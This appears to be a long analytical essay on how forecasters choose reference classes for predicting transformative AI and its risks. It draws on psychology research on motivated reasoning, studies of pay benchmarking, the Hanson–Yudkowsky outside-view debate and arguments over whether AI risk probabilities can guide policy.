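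Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* recently put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. That isn't quite the same milestone as AGI, but for AGI in 2027 or 2028 the formula gives 0.2% with an f of 1/1,000 and only 2.7% with Laplace's 1/2. Arguing over which class to use could therefore still leave a forecaster far from an estimate based on looking at the models.

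### Choosing after seeing the answers

Davidson acknowledges that he sometimes adjusted his inputs after seeing the results. This can be sensible. He rejected Laplace's rule partly because it made AGI 91% likely within a decade of 1956, and an absurd result is a good reason to suspect the method. But someone already sure that AGI is centuries away could use the same procedure to reject every class that suggests otherwise, and each rejection would seem reasonable to them.

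We can work out roughly how much freedom the choice of class gives a forecaster. Suppose that several classes are equally defensible and that their answers are independent draws from the same distribution. Someone who picks a class before seeing any answers will report, on average, an answer at the 50th percentile. Without inventing a number or making an arithmetic mistake, someone who works out five answers and reports the highest will be at the 83rd percentile on average, and someone who reports the lowest will be at the 17th. With twenty answers, these become the 95th and the 5th.

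Freitas-Groff uses five reference classes for extinction, two kinds of average, and horizons of ten and fifty years, which together give twenty figures. They range from less than one in a million to 6.69%, and the highest is more than 90,000 times the lowest. He published all twenty and said which ones he distrusted. Someone else could call any of them "the base rate" for extinction from AI and have a real calculation to support it. A listener who hears only that figure can't tell whether the speaker calculated one or all twenty. If the speaker was always going to report the highest, the listener learns from "6.69%" only that the other nineteen were no higher.

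## Do people choose comparison classes to suit the answer they want?

People can arrive at a base rate they like without deliberately comparing several and picking a favourite. Psychologists have found that people can reach a conclusion that suits them while sincerely trying to be objective. Economists and sociologists have studied two settings where people choose a comparison group and have a financial stake in the result: teachers' pay talks in Pennsylvania and the pay of American chief executives. In both, people tended to choose groups that favoured their own side, though researchers disagree about how much of this is bias. None of this research involved questions about AI.

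### Wanting a conclusion and needing a reason

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda reviewed decades of experiments and distinguished the motive to reach the right answer, whatever it is, from the motive to reach a particular answer. Kunda argued that people who want a particular answer try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the answer only if they succeed.

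People who want to justify a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it. They don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that a different wish might have led them to an equally good case for the opposite view. Psychologists call this an "illusion of objectivity".

In one experiment, Kunda and two colleagues led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. They then asked everyone for memories that showed where they stood between the two. People who had learned to value introversion recalled more introverted episodes and were more likely to recall one first. The facts still limited how people saw themselves. In a related experiment, extraverts still rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to value. Someone judging their own character from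 remembered episodes is estimating a rate from past cases, and they can shift that estimate by recalling a different selection of real episodes.

People also need enough information to justify the answer they want. They usually think better of someone they expect to date, but this favouritism did not appear when experimenters gave them only trivial facts about the person, such as tastes in food. People arguing about AI have plenty of material, because they can choose comparisons from all of history.

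### How a wish can shape a list of cases

The easiest way to get a preferred answer is to stop looking once a reference class gives it. Suppose half the plausible reference classes for AI suggest a low risk and half suggest a high one. Someone who hopes for a low answer goes through them in random order and stops at the first class that gives one. Half of these people will stop after one class, and 94% will stop within four. All of them can truthfully say that they looked for a comparison and reported what they found. Kunda thought that a wish could also affect which cases come to mind, so people who hope for a low answer might never think of the alarming ones.

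People also test unwelcome evidence more strictly. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both sides found more fault with the study they disliked, and they gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample or a missing control. The same habit can distort a base rate. Suppose five of ten past cases ended in disaster, and each of the ten has a real flaw as a comparison with AI. Someone who notices the flaw in only three of the disasters, and excludes those three, will be left with two disasters in seven cases. The base rate falls from 50% to 29%, even though all three objections are correct.

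A vague category makes it easy to redraw the boundary. Most people consider themselves above average on many traits, especially vague ones such as sensitivity, because each person can define the trait by what they are good at. The tendency shrank when experimenters supplied a specific definition. Many classes in the AI debate are at least as vague as "sensitive". "A more intelligent newcomer", for example, can mean humans alone or any primate.

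People can even keep the same comparison class and change their minds about what is normal in it. Kunda and a colleague showed people a contestant who had answered every question in a history quiz correctly. Some expected to play with him and others against him. His future opponents rated him lower than his future teammates did, though still above average. They also gave a higher estimate of how the average student would do on the quiz, which made his perfect score less impressive.

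Finally, people can decide whether to use a base rate at all. In a standard puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run was green. If the witness is right 80% of the time but only 15% of the cars in town are green, the chance that the car was green is about 41%. Most people ignore the 15% and trust the witness. Kunda describes an experiment in which people did use the base rate when they answered as the lawyer for the company that owned the green cars. They thought a green car much less likely to be responsible when green cars were rare. But the experiment could not show whether they would also have used a base rate that hurt their client, so playing a lawyer may simply have made them think harder.

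Many such findings have a more innocent explanation. People on each side of the death penalty debate already had views about it, and it is sensible to doubt a study that contradicts what one has good reason to believe. Kunda tried to rule out this explanation with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but there was no such difference among men, who had presumably heard the same things about coffee. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risk as minor. People seem to have resisted the evidence when it threatened them personally.

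### Teachers and school boards

When a school district in Pennsylvania negotiates a contract with its teachers, both sides refer to salaries in comparable districts. Every district resembles some of its neighbours in size, others in wealth and others in the kind of families it serves, and no rule determines which resemblance counts. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) used these negotiations in *Choosing the Wrong Pond* to study how people choose a comparison group.

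Babcock and colleagues predicted that teachers would earn more in the districts that unions called comparable than in those that school boards called comparable. They also predicted more strikes where the salary gap between the two lists was wider. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, which is based on an interview with Loewenstein, the researchers wrote to every school board president and teachers' union head in the state and asked each to list the nearby towns comparable to their own. Boards consistently listed towns with low salaries, and unions listed towns with high ones. The researchers compared the answers with data on the negotiations, and the results supported both predictions.

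The study is valuable because both sides were describing the same district and knew the area well. They also had good reason to get the comparison right, since a strike hurts both teachers and boards.

The economist David Autor raises several doubts about the study in his slides for a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006). Union leaders may have named well-paid districts as a bargaining tactic, without believing that those were the best comparisons. Some third factor could also produce both the gap and the strikes. For example, a town between rich suburbs and poor farming villages has very different neighbors to choose from as comparisons, and its teachers and board may also have more to fight about. Finally, nobody assigned people at random to lead a union, so those who already believed that teachers deserved more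 may have been more likely to take the job.

Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues addressed much of this in a laboratory experiment. They gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each person predicted what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then tried to agree on a settlement, and delay cost both of them money. Some people learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions.

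People who knew which side they would represent before reading the testimony had more trouble settling than those who found out afterward. Everyone bargained for one side, so tactics alone should not have produced this difference. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers accounted for the gap between the two bargainers' perceptions of the case. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from this and related experiments that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found in an earlier bargaining experiment that biased views of what was fair also predicted how long strikes lasted.

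The bonus helps separate bias from advocacy. An advocate knows which cases they left out, and could give a fair estimate if paid for one. The people in the Texas experiment were paid for accuracy, but knowing their side first still affected how they saw the case. The Pennsylvania survey offered no such payment, so its gap could be a mixture of sincere bias and bargaining tactics.

### Peers for chief executives

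Boards of directors often set a chief executive's pay by looking at a group of peer companies. Richard Grasso's $187 million pay package as head of the New York Stock Exchange became notorious partly because of the peers used. The exchange compared itself with banks and insurers, many of them far larger, and with no other stock exchange. Its own pay consultant acknowledged that the list ignored the usual criteria. But there was a respectable argument for the list, since the exchange competed with those firms for leaders. Grasso's predecessor went on to run the insurer Aetna, and Grasso's successor came from Citicorp.

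American companies have had to name their peers since December 2006, which lets researchers check whether such lists are typical. *Inside the black box* (Faulkender and Yang, 2010) examined 657 large companies, which named an average of about 18 peers each. Most of the choices looked sensible, since companies favoured peers of similar size in the same industry. But between two equally similar candidates, a company was more likely to choose the one that paid its chief executive more. Faulkender and Yang also controlled for how prominent the companies were and whether top executives had moved between them.

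This might only mean that ambitious companies compete for expensive people. To check, Faulkender and Yang looked at which companies favoured highly paid peers most. The tendency was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board, where the chief executive had been in the job longer, and where the directors were busy with other boards. One would expect chief executives to have the most influence over their own pay at these companies.

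Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2012), in *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*, agree that companies choose highly paid peers but argue that they do so mostly to reward talent. They compared the chosen peers with others that matched the company equally well on paper. The chosen ones paid 13.3% more according to one statistical model and 3.7% more according to another. (The models differ about which peers a neutral company would have picked, so a researcher who wants to measure bias in a comparison group has to choose a comparison group too.)

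They then split this extra pay into a part predicted by signs of talent and a part predicted by signs of weak oversight, such as defences against takeover. The signs of talent included the chief executive's past results, the size of the firms they had run and how often the business press mentioned them. The talent part had between two and almost ten times as much effect on pay. It was also linked to better company performance later, while the oversight part was linked to worse performance or no difference.

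That is a serious reply, but the split depends on how accurately each set of signs measures its target. A chief executive's private influence over a board is harder to measure than past results. If the signs of weak oversight miss most of that influence, the self-serving part will look smaller than it is.

de Vaan and DiPrete, in *Impression Management and the Biasing of Executive Pay Benchmarks*, tried another approach. They followed more than 1,400 peer groups over several years and compared them with "natural" groups, chosen neutrally. The real groups leaned towards higher pay. They also looked at which peers companies added and dropped. A chief executive's talent doesn't change much from year to year, so if the same person is still in charge, talent gives the company little reason to swap a peer that pays modestly for one that pays well. De Vaan and DiPrete found that such changes often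 served to keep the bias in place, and concluded that talent does not generally explain it. They call the practice impression management, which makes it a form of deliberate advocacy aimed at shareholders.

Their account also explains why a company might change its peers. Suppose nine natural peers pay their chief executives $4 million, $5 million and so on up to $12 million, and the company wants to pay $11 million. That is more than seven of the nine pay, and shareholders may ask why. If the company replaces the three lowest payers with firms that pay $13 million, $14 million and $15 million, $11 million becomes the group's median. Six of the nine peers are unchanged, and the board can say that it pays the going rate.

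A board that believed its chief executive was exceptional could keep the ordinary peers and defend paying near the top of the range, and shareholders could then examine its reasons. So even if Albuquerque and colleagues are right about talent, changing the peers hides a judgement that the board could have made openly. A forecaster has the same choice. Someone who thinks AI is safer than most dangerous technologies can start from the record of dangerous technologies and explain why AI's risk should be lower. If they instead switch to a milder class and call the result the base rate, readers can't see their reasons for thinking AI safer.

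### How much of this applies to AI?

The union leaders and chief executives had an obvious interest in one answer. It is often harder to tell which answer someone arguing about AI wants. A person who predicts extinction presumably doesn't hope for it, though they may hope to be proved right, or at least not to look foolish. Some people in the debate have money or a career at stake, but it isn't always clear which answer would benefit them. Accusations about motive can also be wrong, as they seem to have been in the dispute over the Neanderthals.

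However, a motive need not involve much money. Kunda's quiz players had little at stake beyond a game, and their judgements still shifted. The importance of the subject doesn't offer much protection either. Kunda suspected that people who faced serious consequences for being wrong might put more effort into justifying what they already wanted to believe, though in 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

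In some ways the AI debate leaves more room for bias. The negotiators in Pennsylvania had to choose from a limited number of nearby towns, and both sides could look up what those towns paid. People arguing about AI can choose from all of history, and the available base rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A slight preference for the class that gives the answer they want could therefore change a forecast about AI much more than it would change a teacher's salary. We can reasonably expect some motivated choice on every side of the debate, but the figures from pay negotiations don't show how common it is or who is doing it.

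Researchers could repeat the Pennsylvania survey by asking people who write about AI to list the past cases they consider comparable, and having outsiders look up how each case ended. This would show whether optimists and pessimists choose different cases, but not whether their choices came from their views or the other way round.

An experiment could better test whether wanting a particular answer causes people to choose a class that supports it. Researchers would use questions about AI that will be settled within a year, such as whether a company's revenue will double. They would promise a random half of the participants a bonus if the answer turns out to be yes, and the other half a bonus if it is no. Everyone would then pick the best reference class from the same list, and earn a further payment if their choice matched a neutral panel's. Some participants would see the base rate for each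 class, and others would see only a description. If the two halves choose differently when they can see the base rates, but similarly when they can't, they are choosing classes for the answers those classes give.

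## How can a motivated choice be told from an honest disagreement?

Researchers studying chief executives' pay could look for bias because they had hundreds of companies to compare. A reader of an essay about AI usually has one author and one comparison, and the author will have a respectable reason for choosing it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how much this matters long before AI was in the news.

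### A mailing-list argument from 2005

In October 2005, Hanson posted to a thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in radical future technologies. Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture how an innovation would come about, when they should look at how long similar ones have taken. Yudkowsky (2005) replied that no past situation was similar enough to AI to support an outside view. Yudkowsky added that people could still draw analogies, but tended to choose them "after the analogizer has already decided what the results ought to be".

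Hanson answered that anyone who works hard enough can bias any kind of analysis, and that an outside view may still be better than the alternatives. He then used Yudkowsky's claim that AI was unique to define a reference class: all the occasions when someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it existed. One could count how often the predicted events happened and how long they took.

Yudkowsky called this class obviously biased, because anyone proposing it already has a good idea of what the data will look like. He asked why not use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N, as both of Hanson's do. There was also no existing list of cases, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what belonged on it, and would probably remember successes or failures depending on their thesis. Kunda's experiments on memory suggest that he was right to worry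 about selective memory.

Hanson agreed that leaving out cases because of which way they push the result can bias it. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view was usually a big improvement. He pointed out that simple formulas often beat expert intuition.

That is true, but researchers learned it in fields with plenty of recorded outcomes, so it doesn't tell us whether a crude class beats careful reasoning about AI. Still, Hanson's class was better than Yudkowsky acknowledged. Hanson had a hunch about the rate but no figure, so the data could have surprised him, especially if someone else had collected them.

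Rejecting every reference class can also be a motivated choice, since it leaves people free to rely on their own reasoning. Yudkowsky at least applied the rule to himself, and said nobody could give a numerical estimate of when AI would arrive.

### Five questions to ask

The argument suggests some questions to ask about any comparison:

- Did the speaker name the class before knowing its base rate?
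- Does the speaker use the same class for other questions to which it applies?
- Would the speaker keep the class if it gave the opposite answer?
- Does the speaker give good reasons for leaving cases out?
- Does the class change when someone challenges it?

Hanson had tried something like the first in September 1998. In a message titled *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked Yudkowsky, who was defending the idea of sudden and very rapid economic growth, to begin by saying which other growth processes he would accept as relevant. The candidates included the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities and the domestication of animals. This is good practice, because it stops both people from dropping a comparison once it counts against their view. But it didn't keep them from knowing the results in advance, because Hanson had already worked out, three months earlier, what the history of economic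 growth implied.

In the AI debate, people know roughly what almost every reference class will show before they choose it. Everyone knows, for example, that humanity has survived its inventions so far and that mammoths died out after encountering humans. Choosing a class with a known result is therefore only weak evidence of a motivated choice.

The problem is more serious when cases are included in the class because of how they turned out. In September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he was comparing these fears to past panics, the comparison can only suggest that they are exaggerated, because people call an alarm a panic when they think it was exaggerated, which leaves out alarms about real dangers. Sacks may only have meant that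 people are overreacting now, but that is a conclusion and needs separate support.

### Hostile aliens and friendly machines

Many people who want to broadcast messages to aliens assume that any advanced aliens must be peaceful. In a passage reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Alien Invasion*, Hanson called this a good example of how badly theory can do compared with the closest track record. He said the record of contact between cultures, species and biomes was not very encouraging.

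In 2010, in the comments under Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson said that the obvious outside view of future contact with aliens was previous contact. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead start from a trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as the parties became more advanced, and extrapolate to extremely peaceful aliens. He thought Hanson reasoned in much this way when predicting that AIs would trade with us, and asked, "Why extrapolate for AIs but not for aliens?" Yudkowsky said that in cases like these, people "perform a selective search for a reference class ...".

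Hanson argued in 2008 that wars happen between groups that live apart. That argument gives a reason to use different reference classes for aliens and AI, even though the switch looks like a clear case of choosing a class to suit the answer. Robots would be part of our economy, while aliens would live about as far from us as anyone could. So he could consistently use the record of contact between separate societies for aliens, and the record of groups that share an economy for AI.

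Some historical evidence supports this distinction. Peter Turchin, who studies long-run patterns in history, agrees that violence per person has declined, and says large cooperating groups suppressed violence among their own members. But he thinks the history of wars between culturally dissimilar peoples suggests that contact with aliens would probably not be peaceful.

If cultural distance is what matters, we need to ask how distant AI systems are from us. Language models learn from human writing, which should make them less foreign than aliens but doesn't settle whether they will want what we want. People can investigate that question without deciding whether Hanson was being selective.

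Hanson has also used a different reference class to predict when AI will arrive. In an interview some years ago, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compared the AI boom of the time with earlier booms, saw no obvious difference, and put human-level AI at least a century away. His record of growth modes also gives dates, but they span two centuries, which is a decent reason to use another class. Many people now think the interview's forecast was much too cautious, but that is a separate question from whether his choice of class was motivated.

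The economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks many disaster scenarios are unlikely, put a similar challenge to people who worry about AI. He asked those who fear only some of these scenarios why those nightmares are "so much more compelling" than the rest. Yudkowsky (2016) replied with a list of claims, including that intelligence can serve almost any goal and that an AI needn't hate people to harm them, and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) answered point by point. For example, he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of that item too full of jargon to judge.

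Caplan's question was fair, and the answer was useful because it gave him specific claims to dispute. Someone who had picked AI from a list of disasters for no good reason would have found it harder to make such specific claims.

### If the class gave the opposite answer

We can look for an unwelcome conclusion that a person's comparison also supports and see how the person responds to it, since we can't observe whether they would have kept the comparison if its outcome had been different.

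Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the most advanced AI models, "like airplanes, should be required to go through technical testing and auditing". The analogy is sensible in some ways, since engineers can test both planes and models before the public uses them. But opponents of early regulation could also cite aviation to argue that governments should wait to see what goes wrong with AI. The United States passed its first federal law on aircraft safety in 1926, more than twenty years after the Wright brothers flew, and investigators have since improved the rules by studying crashes.

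Amodei could reply that the first serious AI accident might be too big to learn from. That's a good reply, but it relies on a difference between AI and aeroplanes, so the case for testing early needs an argument beyond the analogy, which supports only testing in general.

*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong commentary on another essay by Amodei, says his strategy relies on a more hopeful comparison, humanity's history of pulling through at the last minute. It jokingly likens this to Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer, fictional heroes who survive because their writers decide they will. If the history is reassuring, an opponent of regulation could cite it as evidence that new rules are unnecessary. Amodei could answer that people pull through by making rules in time, but he would then have to show that this happened in the past cases.

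### Leaving cases out

People are often suspicious of anyone who says "this case is different". Yudkowsky made fun of that suspicion in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which Plato argues that being alive and being dead must produce each other, because sleeping and waking do. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of pointing out differences to avoid a generalization he would prefer to deny. But the companion is right, because a dead person lacks the working body that lets a sleeper wake up.

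When someone leaves out a case because it differs from AI, anyone can check whether that difference would affect the outcome. It is a bad sign when the only reason for leaving out a case is how it turned out. James Lewis openly did this when he left nuclear weapons out of his list of mistaken scares. We can't use a list to estimate how often scares are mistaken if the real dangers have been removed from it.

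### Changing the class under challenge

In the discussion around the LessWrong post *In defense of the outside view*, a sceptic told readers to look up past announcements by AI researchers such as Doug Lenat and Ben Goertzel, and by Yudkowsky. A critic objected to grouping people who predict AI within ten years with others. The sceptic replied that the critic might have become more flexible about dates since 1998 but was still making statements about the future of technology, "so my reference class includes you".

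The class had grown from people who announce AI to people who say anything about future technology. Many such statements come true, including mundane ones about faster computers, so the failures of a few AI researchers no longer establish how often the class is wrong. The sceptic then predicted that something else would happen instead of AI, as happened with flying cars. That prediction is also about future technology, so the sceptic belongs in the class too.

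It is fine to change a reference class in response to a good objection, as long as the base rate is recalculated for the new class. The sceptic could have narrowed the class to people who gave dates, or widened it to all technological predictions, and counted again.

### What the answers can't prove

An honest person can fail several of these tests. Someone with a theory of how AI works will find some past events more relevant than others, and may never have thought about how the same class applies to aliens. A careful partisan can pass them all by choosing a favourable class early, using it everywhere and refusing to change it. An outsider can't easily tell this stubbornness from principle. The tests also don't show how many other classes a person tried in private.

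A single choice of reference class is weak evidence of motive. Suppose a writer chooses between two equally good classes on each of ten unrelated questions, and picks the more reassuring one every time. If the writer were tossing a coin, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024, whereas a single reassuring choice would happen half the time. Even ten in a row wouldn't prove wishful thinking, since the writer might sincerely believe that the world is safer than most people suppose, and so find reassuring cases more typical.

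In 2005 Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a reference class "obvious", because he thought every item on a list of criteria would be another opportunity for motivated reasoning. The five questions have the same weakness. Hardly any text passes all of them, so a person who asks them only about opponents will almost always find something suspicious.

Finally, a person can choose the best reference class for a bad reason. A pessimist might pick the extinction of the megafauna because it is frightening, but the comparison may still be a good guide to AI.

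### Who gains from the answer?

Since the tests are inconclusive, people often argue about motives directly, and nearly everyone in the AI debate has something at stake. AI companies want customers, investors and acceptable rules. Safety groups raise money from people who fear AI, and their critics can win readers by calling those fears silly. People on the worried side have attributed their opponents' views to libertarian politics, and some opponents have replied that fear helps fundraising. Officials have to consider voters. In October, shortly before the midterm elections, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the industry's leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability".

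Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. If a speaker would have offered the same comparison whether or not it was a good one, hearing it is not evidence either way, so a listener who thought the risk of catastrophe was 10% should still think so. People who have exposed a motive often treat it as evidence for the opposite conclusion and lower their estimate to, say, 2%.

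Motives can also be too easy to find. When the head of an AI company says that AI is dangerous, critics can say he is advertising how powerful his product is. If he said it was safe, they could say he was protecting his sales. Because self-interest could explain either statement, it gives us no reason to distrust one more than the other.

Sacks's criticism of Amodei's proposals is an argument from motive that people can partly check. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report from December, says that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, for instance rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Amodei had proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model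 to help develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

We can ask whom compulsory audits and the pause would hurt without knowing what Amodei really wants. An audit may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so compulsory audits could help Anthropic against smaller competitors, unless the law exempts small companies. The pause would most hurt companies whose new models are good enough to speed up research, and Anthropic is one of them. Regulatory capture is therefore a more plausible explanation for the audits than for the pause. Even if it explained both, the audits might still prevent accidents.

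Sacks has also given a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thinks product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline AI companies. Under product liability, people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Anyone can examine how well this has worked in other industries. One objection is that liability deters a company less when the possible damage is far greater than the company could pay, and this objection would be equally strong if Anthropic's lawyers made it.

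Motive matters more when a comparison rests on the speaker's own judgement. Anyone can look up which large mammals died out after humans arrived, so it doesn't matter whether the person citing them runs a safety charity. But if a company says its unpublished tests show that its newest model is much like earlier, harmless ones, outsiders have to trust the company's idea of "much like", and they can reasonably take into account that it wants to sell the model.

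Courts regularly have to tell motivated choices from honest disagreements, because each side pays its own experts. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, warns that statistical evidence can be manipulated through the choice of reference class, and gives property valuation and drug smuggling as examples. Courts still hear paid experts, but let the other side question them about their reasons.

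A known bias can even be useful. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Sørensen 2018) shows mathematically that when people expect a biased party to select the evidence, the selection can make the evidence more or less accurate, depending on how the data are distributed. It becomes more accurate when the errors follow the normal bell curve. Suppose there are five reference classes for a risk, and each misses the true figure by about 10 percentage points in a random direction. Someone who always reports the highest of the five will be about 12 points too high on average. A listener who knows this can subtract 12 and will then typically be off by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a class picked at random.

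This calculation assumes that the classes' errors are independent and average zero, which is doubtful for AI. The listener also has to know how many classes the speaker looked at. If the speaker looked at twenty and the listener assumes five, the corrected figure will still be about 7 points too high on average.

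## Does transformative AI have a usable reference class at all?

If no reference class is good enough to use, there is little point in asking whether someone chose one honestly. Some people think no class is good enough for AI, and they are probably right that none gives a trustworthy estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. But people who give up on reference classes still have to decide what to do about AI, and most of them reason about causes instead, which also leaves room for motivated choice.

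### Homework and self-improving AI

*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) is the best-known case against using any reference class for self-improving AI. Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for some things. He cites an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

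Yudkowsky then imagines having records of a few hundred pieces of homework, which students planned to finish eight to ten days early and finished one or two days early. If a new student with a similar record plans to finish eight days early, we can confidently predict that they will finish one day early, and offer a bet if they insist that this time is different. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn. There are plenty of past cases, they resemble the new one as much as they resemble each other, and much the same forces produced all of them.

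All of these conditions matter. Hanson's growth modes might meet the similarity condition, because animal brains and farming differ from each other about as much as either differs from AI. But there are only a few growth modes, and nobody thinks the same process enlarged both brains and economies.

Without such conditions, people end up playing "reference class tennis". Hanson proposes jumps in economic growth as the class, taw proposes failed prophecies, and no rule decides between them. Yudkowsky objected most to people who propose a class and then treat any further argument as a sign of bias. Experiments have shown that students make better predictions when they rely only on their own past record, but no experiment has shown this for people forecasting AI. When Yudkowsky reasoned from causes, he made only weak predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself rapidly on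 its own instead of speeding up along with the whole economy.

His standard would rule out some forecasts that worked. When people feared in the 1890s that coal would run out, and in the 1960s that food would, anyone who looked only at economic growth over earlier twenty-year periods would have correctly predicted more growth, even though those periods were not much like balls from one barrel. But in both cases things went on as before, and the same method would have missed the industrial revolution.

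Hanson had already answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument in *Parsing The Parable*, his response to the dialogue about Plato. He wrote that inside and outside views are both valuable, and "typically of roughly comparable value". When people know little about a subject, the outside view becomes less useful because they disagree more about which past cases to include and how to describe them. But the inside view does too, because the forecaster has to pick a few causes out of many and guess how strong each one is. Ignorance alone is therefore no reason to switch from the outside view to the inside view. This is a good point, and Yudkowsky's homework example doesn't answer it.

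In the comments on the 2010 post, Hanson denied that he had tried to end the argument. He saw outside and inside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views using concepts close to the surface, such as economic output, and inside views using hidden concepts and longer chains of inference. He proposed judging each concept by its reliability and track record, and asked Yudkowsky to do this for "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky preferred to remove the labels, list the bare events and see how much they imply. He thought the invention of farming, described this way, implies very little about an AI that redesigns itself.

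Hanson's test works well for a concept that people have often used to make similar forecasts. But a concept's track record is also a set of past cases, and somebody has to decide which ones count. For instance, intelligence test scores predict people's school results fairly well, but that is almost no evidence about whether a machine could improve its own design.

### When a number has to justify a law

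In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim about governments that restrict what people may do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly. They argue that such a government owes the public an explanation, and that a forecaster's estimate of, say, 10% isn't enough unless it is supported by past cases, a theory or the forecaster's record of good judgement. They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

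Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much the estimate depends on that choice. For car accidents, it might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit would have. Freitas-Groff's figures support their view, since the highest average among his reference classes was more than 1,200 times the lowest.

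Even without a reference class, we can give an unprecedented event a well-founded probability if a reliable theory connects it to things that have happened. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have recorded. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has such a theory for AI, because the unknowns concern technical progress and government.

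Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record can't help. They compare a forecaster who always states the true chance of an event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score. However, they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, luck affects both scores, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough. About a thousand would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. That is still a lot of questions, and someone who is good at forecasting rare political events may be bad at forecasting AI, so a weaker form of the argument still holds.

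An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that numbers are useful even for unique events, because words like "negligible" also imply an estimate and people read them very differently. The employee imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the catastrophe estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The error helps the employee's case, since nobody could have spotted it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

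Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this. They say they largely agree with Scott Alexander, who defends giving probabilities to one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. A probability can be a clear way to express a belief and still be a poor reason to stop a company from releasing its model.

In Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the test of a useful probability is whether events could correct it. In 1662 John Graunt estimated from parish records that about 36 in every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. If he had been badly wrong, the next year's records would have shown it. No record could correct a 15% chance of extinction in this way. The essay recommends acting without a number, for example by funding several approaches, choosing cheap measures that can be reversed, and setting limits on observable harm. It notes that governments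 prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. But there have been several pandemics in the past century, so officials have a rough base rate for them, whether or not they write it down, and they have none for AI.

### What people mean by "outside view"

Someone once told Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, that people must use the outside view to understand a sudden takeoff in AI because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many such takeoffs. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he recommends that people stop using the phrase.

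He had heard people use "outside view" to mean extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias, deferring to experts, stating a gut feeling, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He also listed the meanings of "inside view", and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. The evidence for the outside view comes from forecasts based on reference classes, so he worried that people were giving their intuitions undeserved credibility by calling them the outside view.

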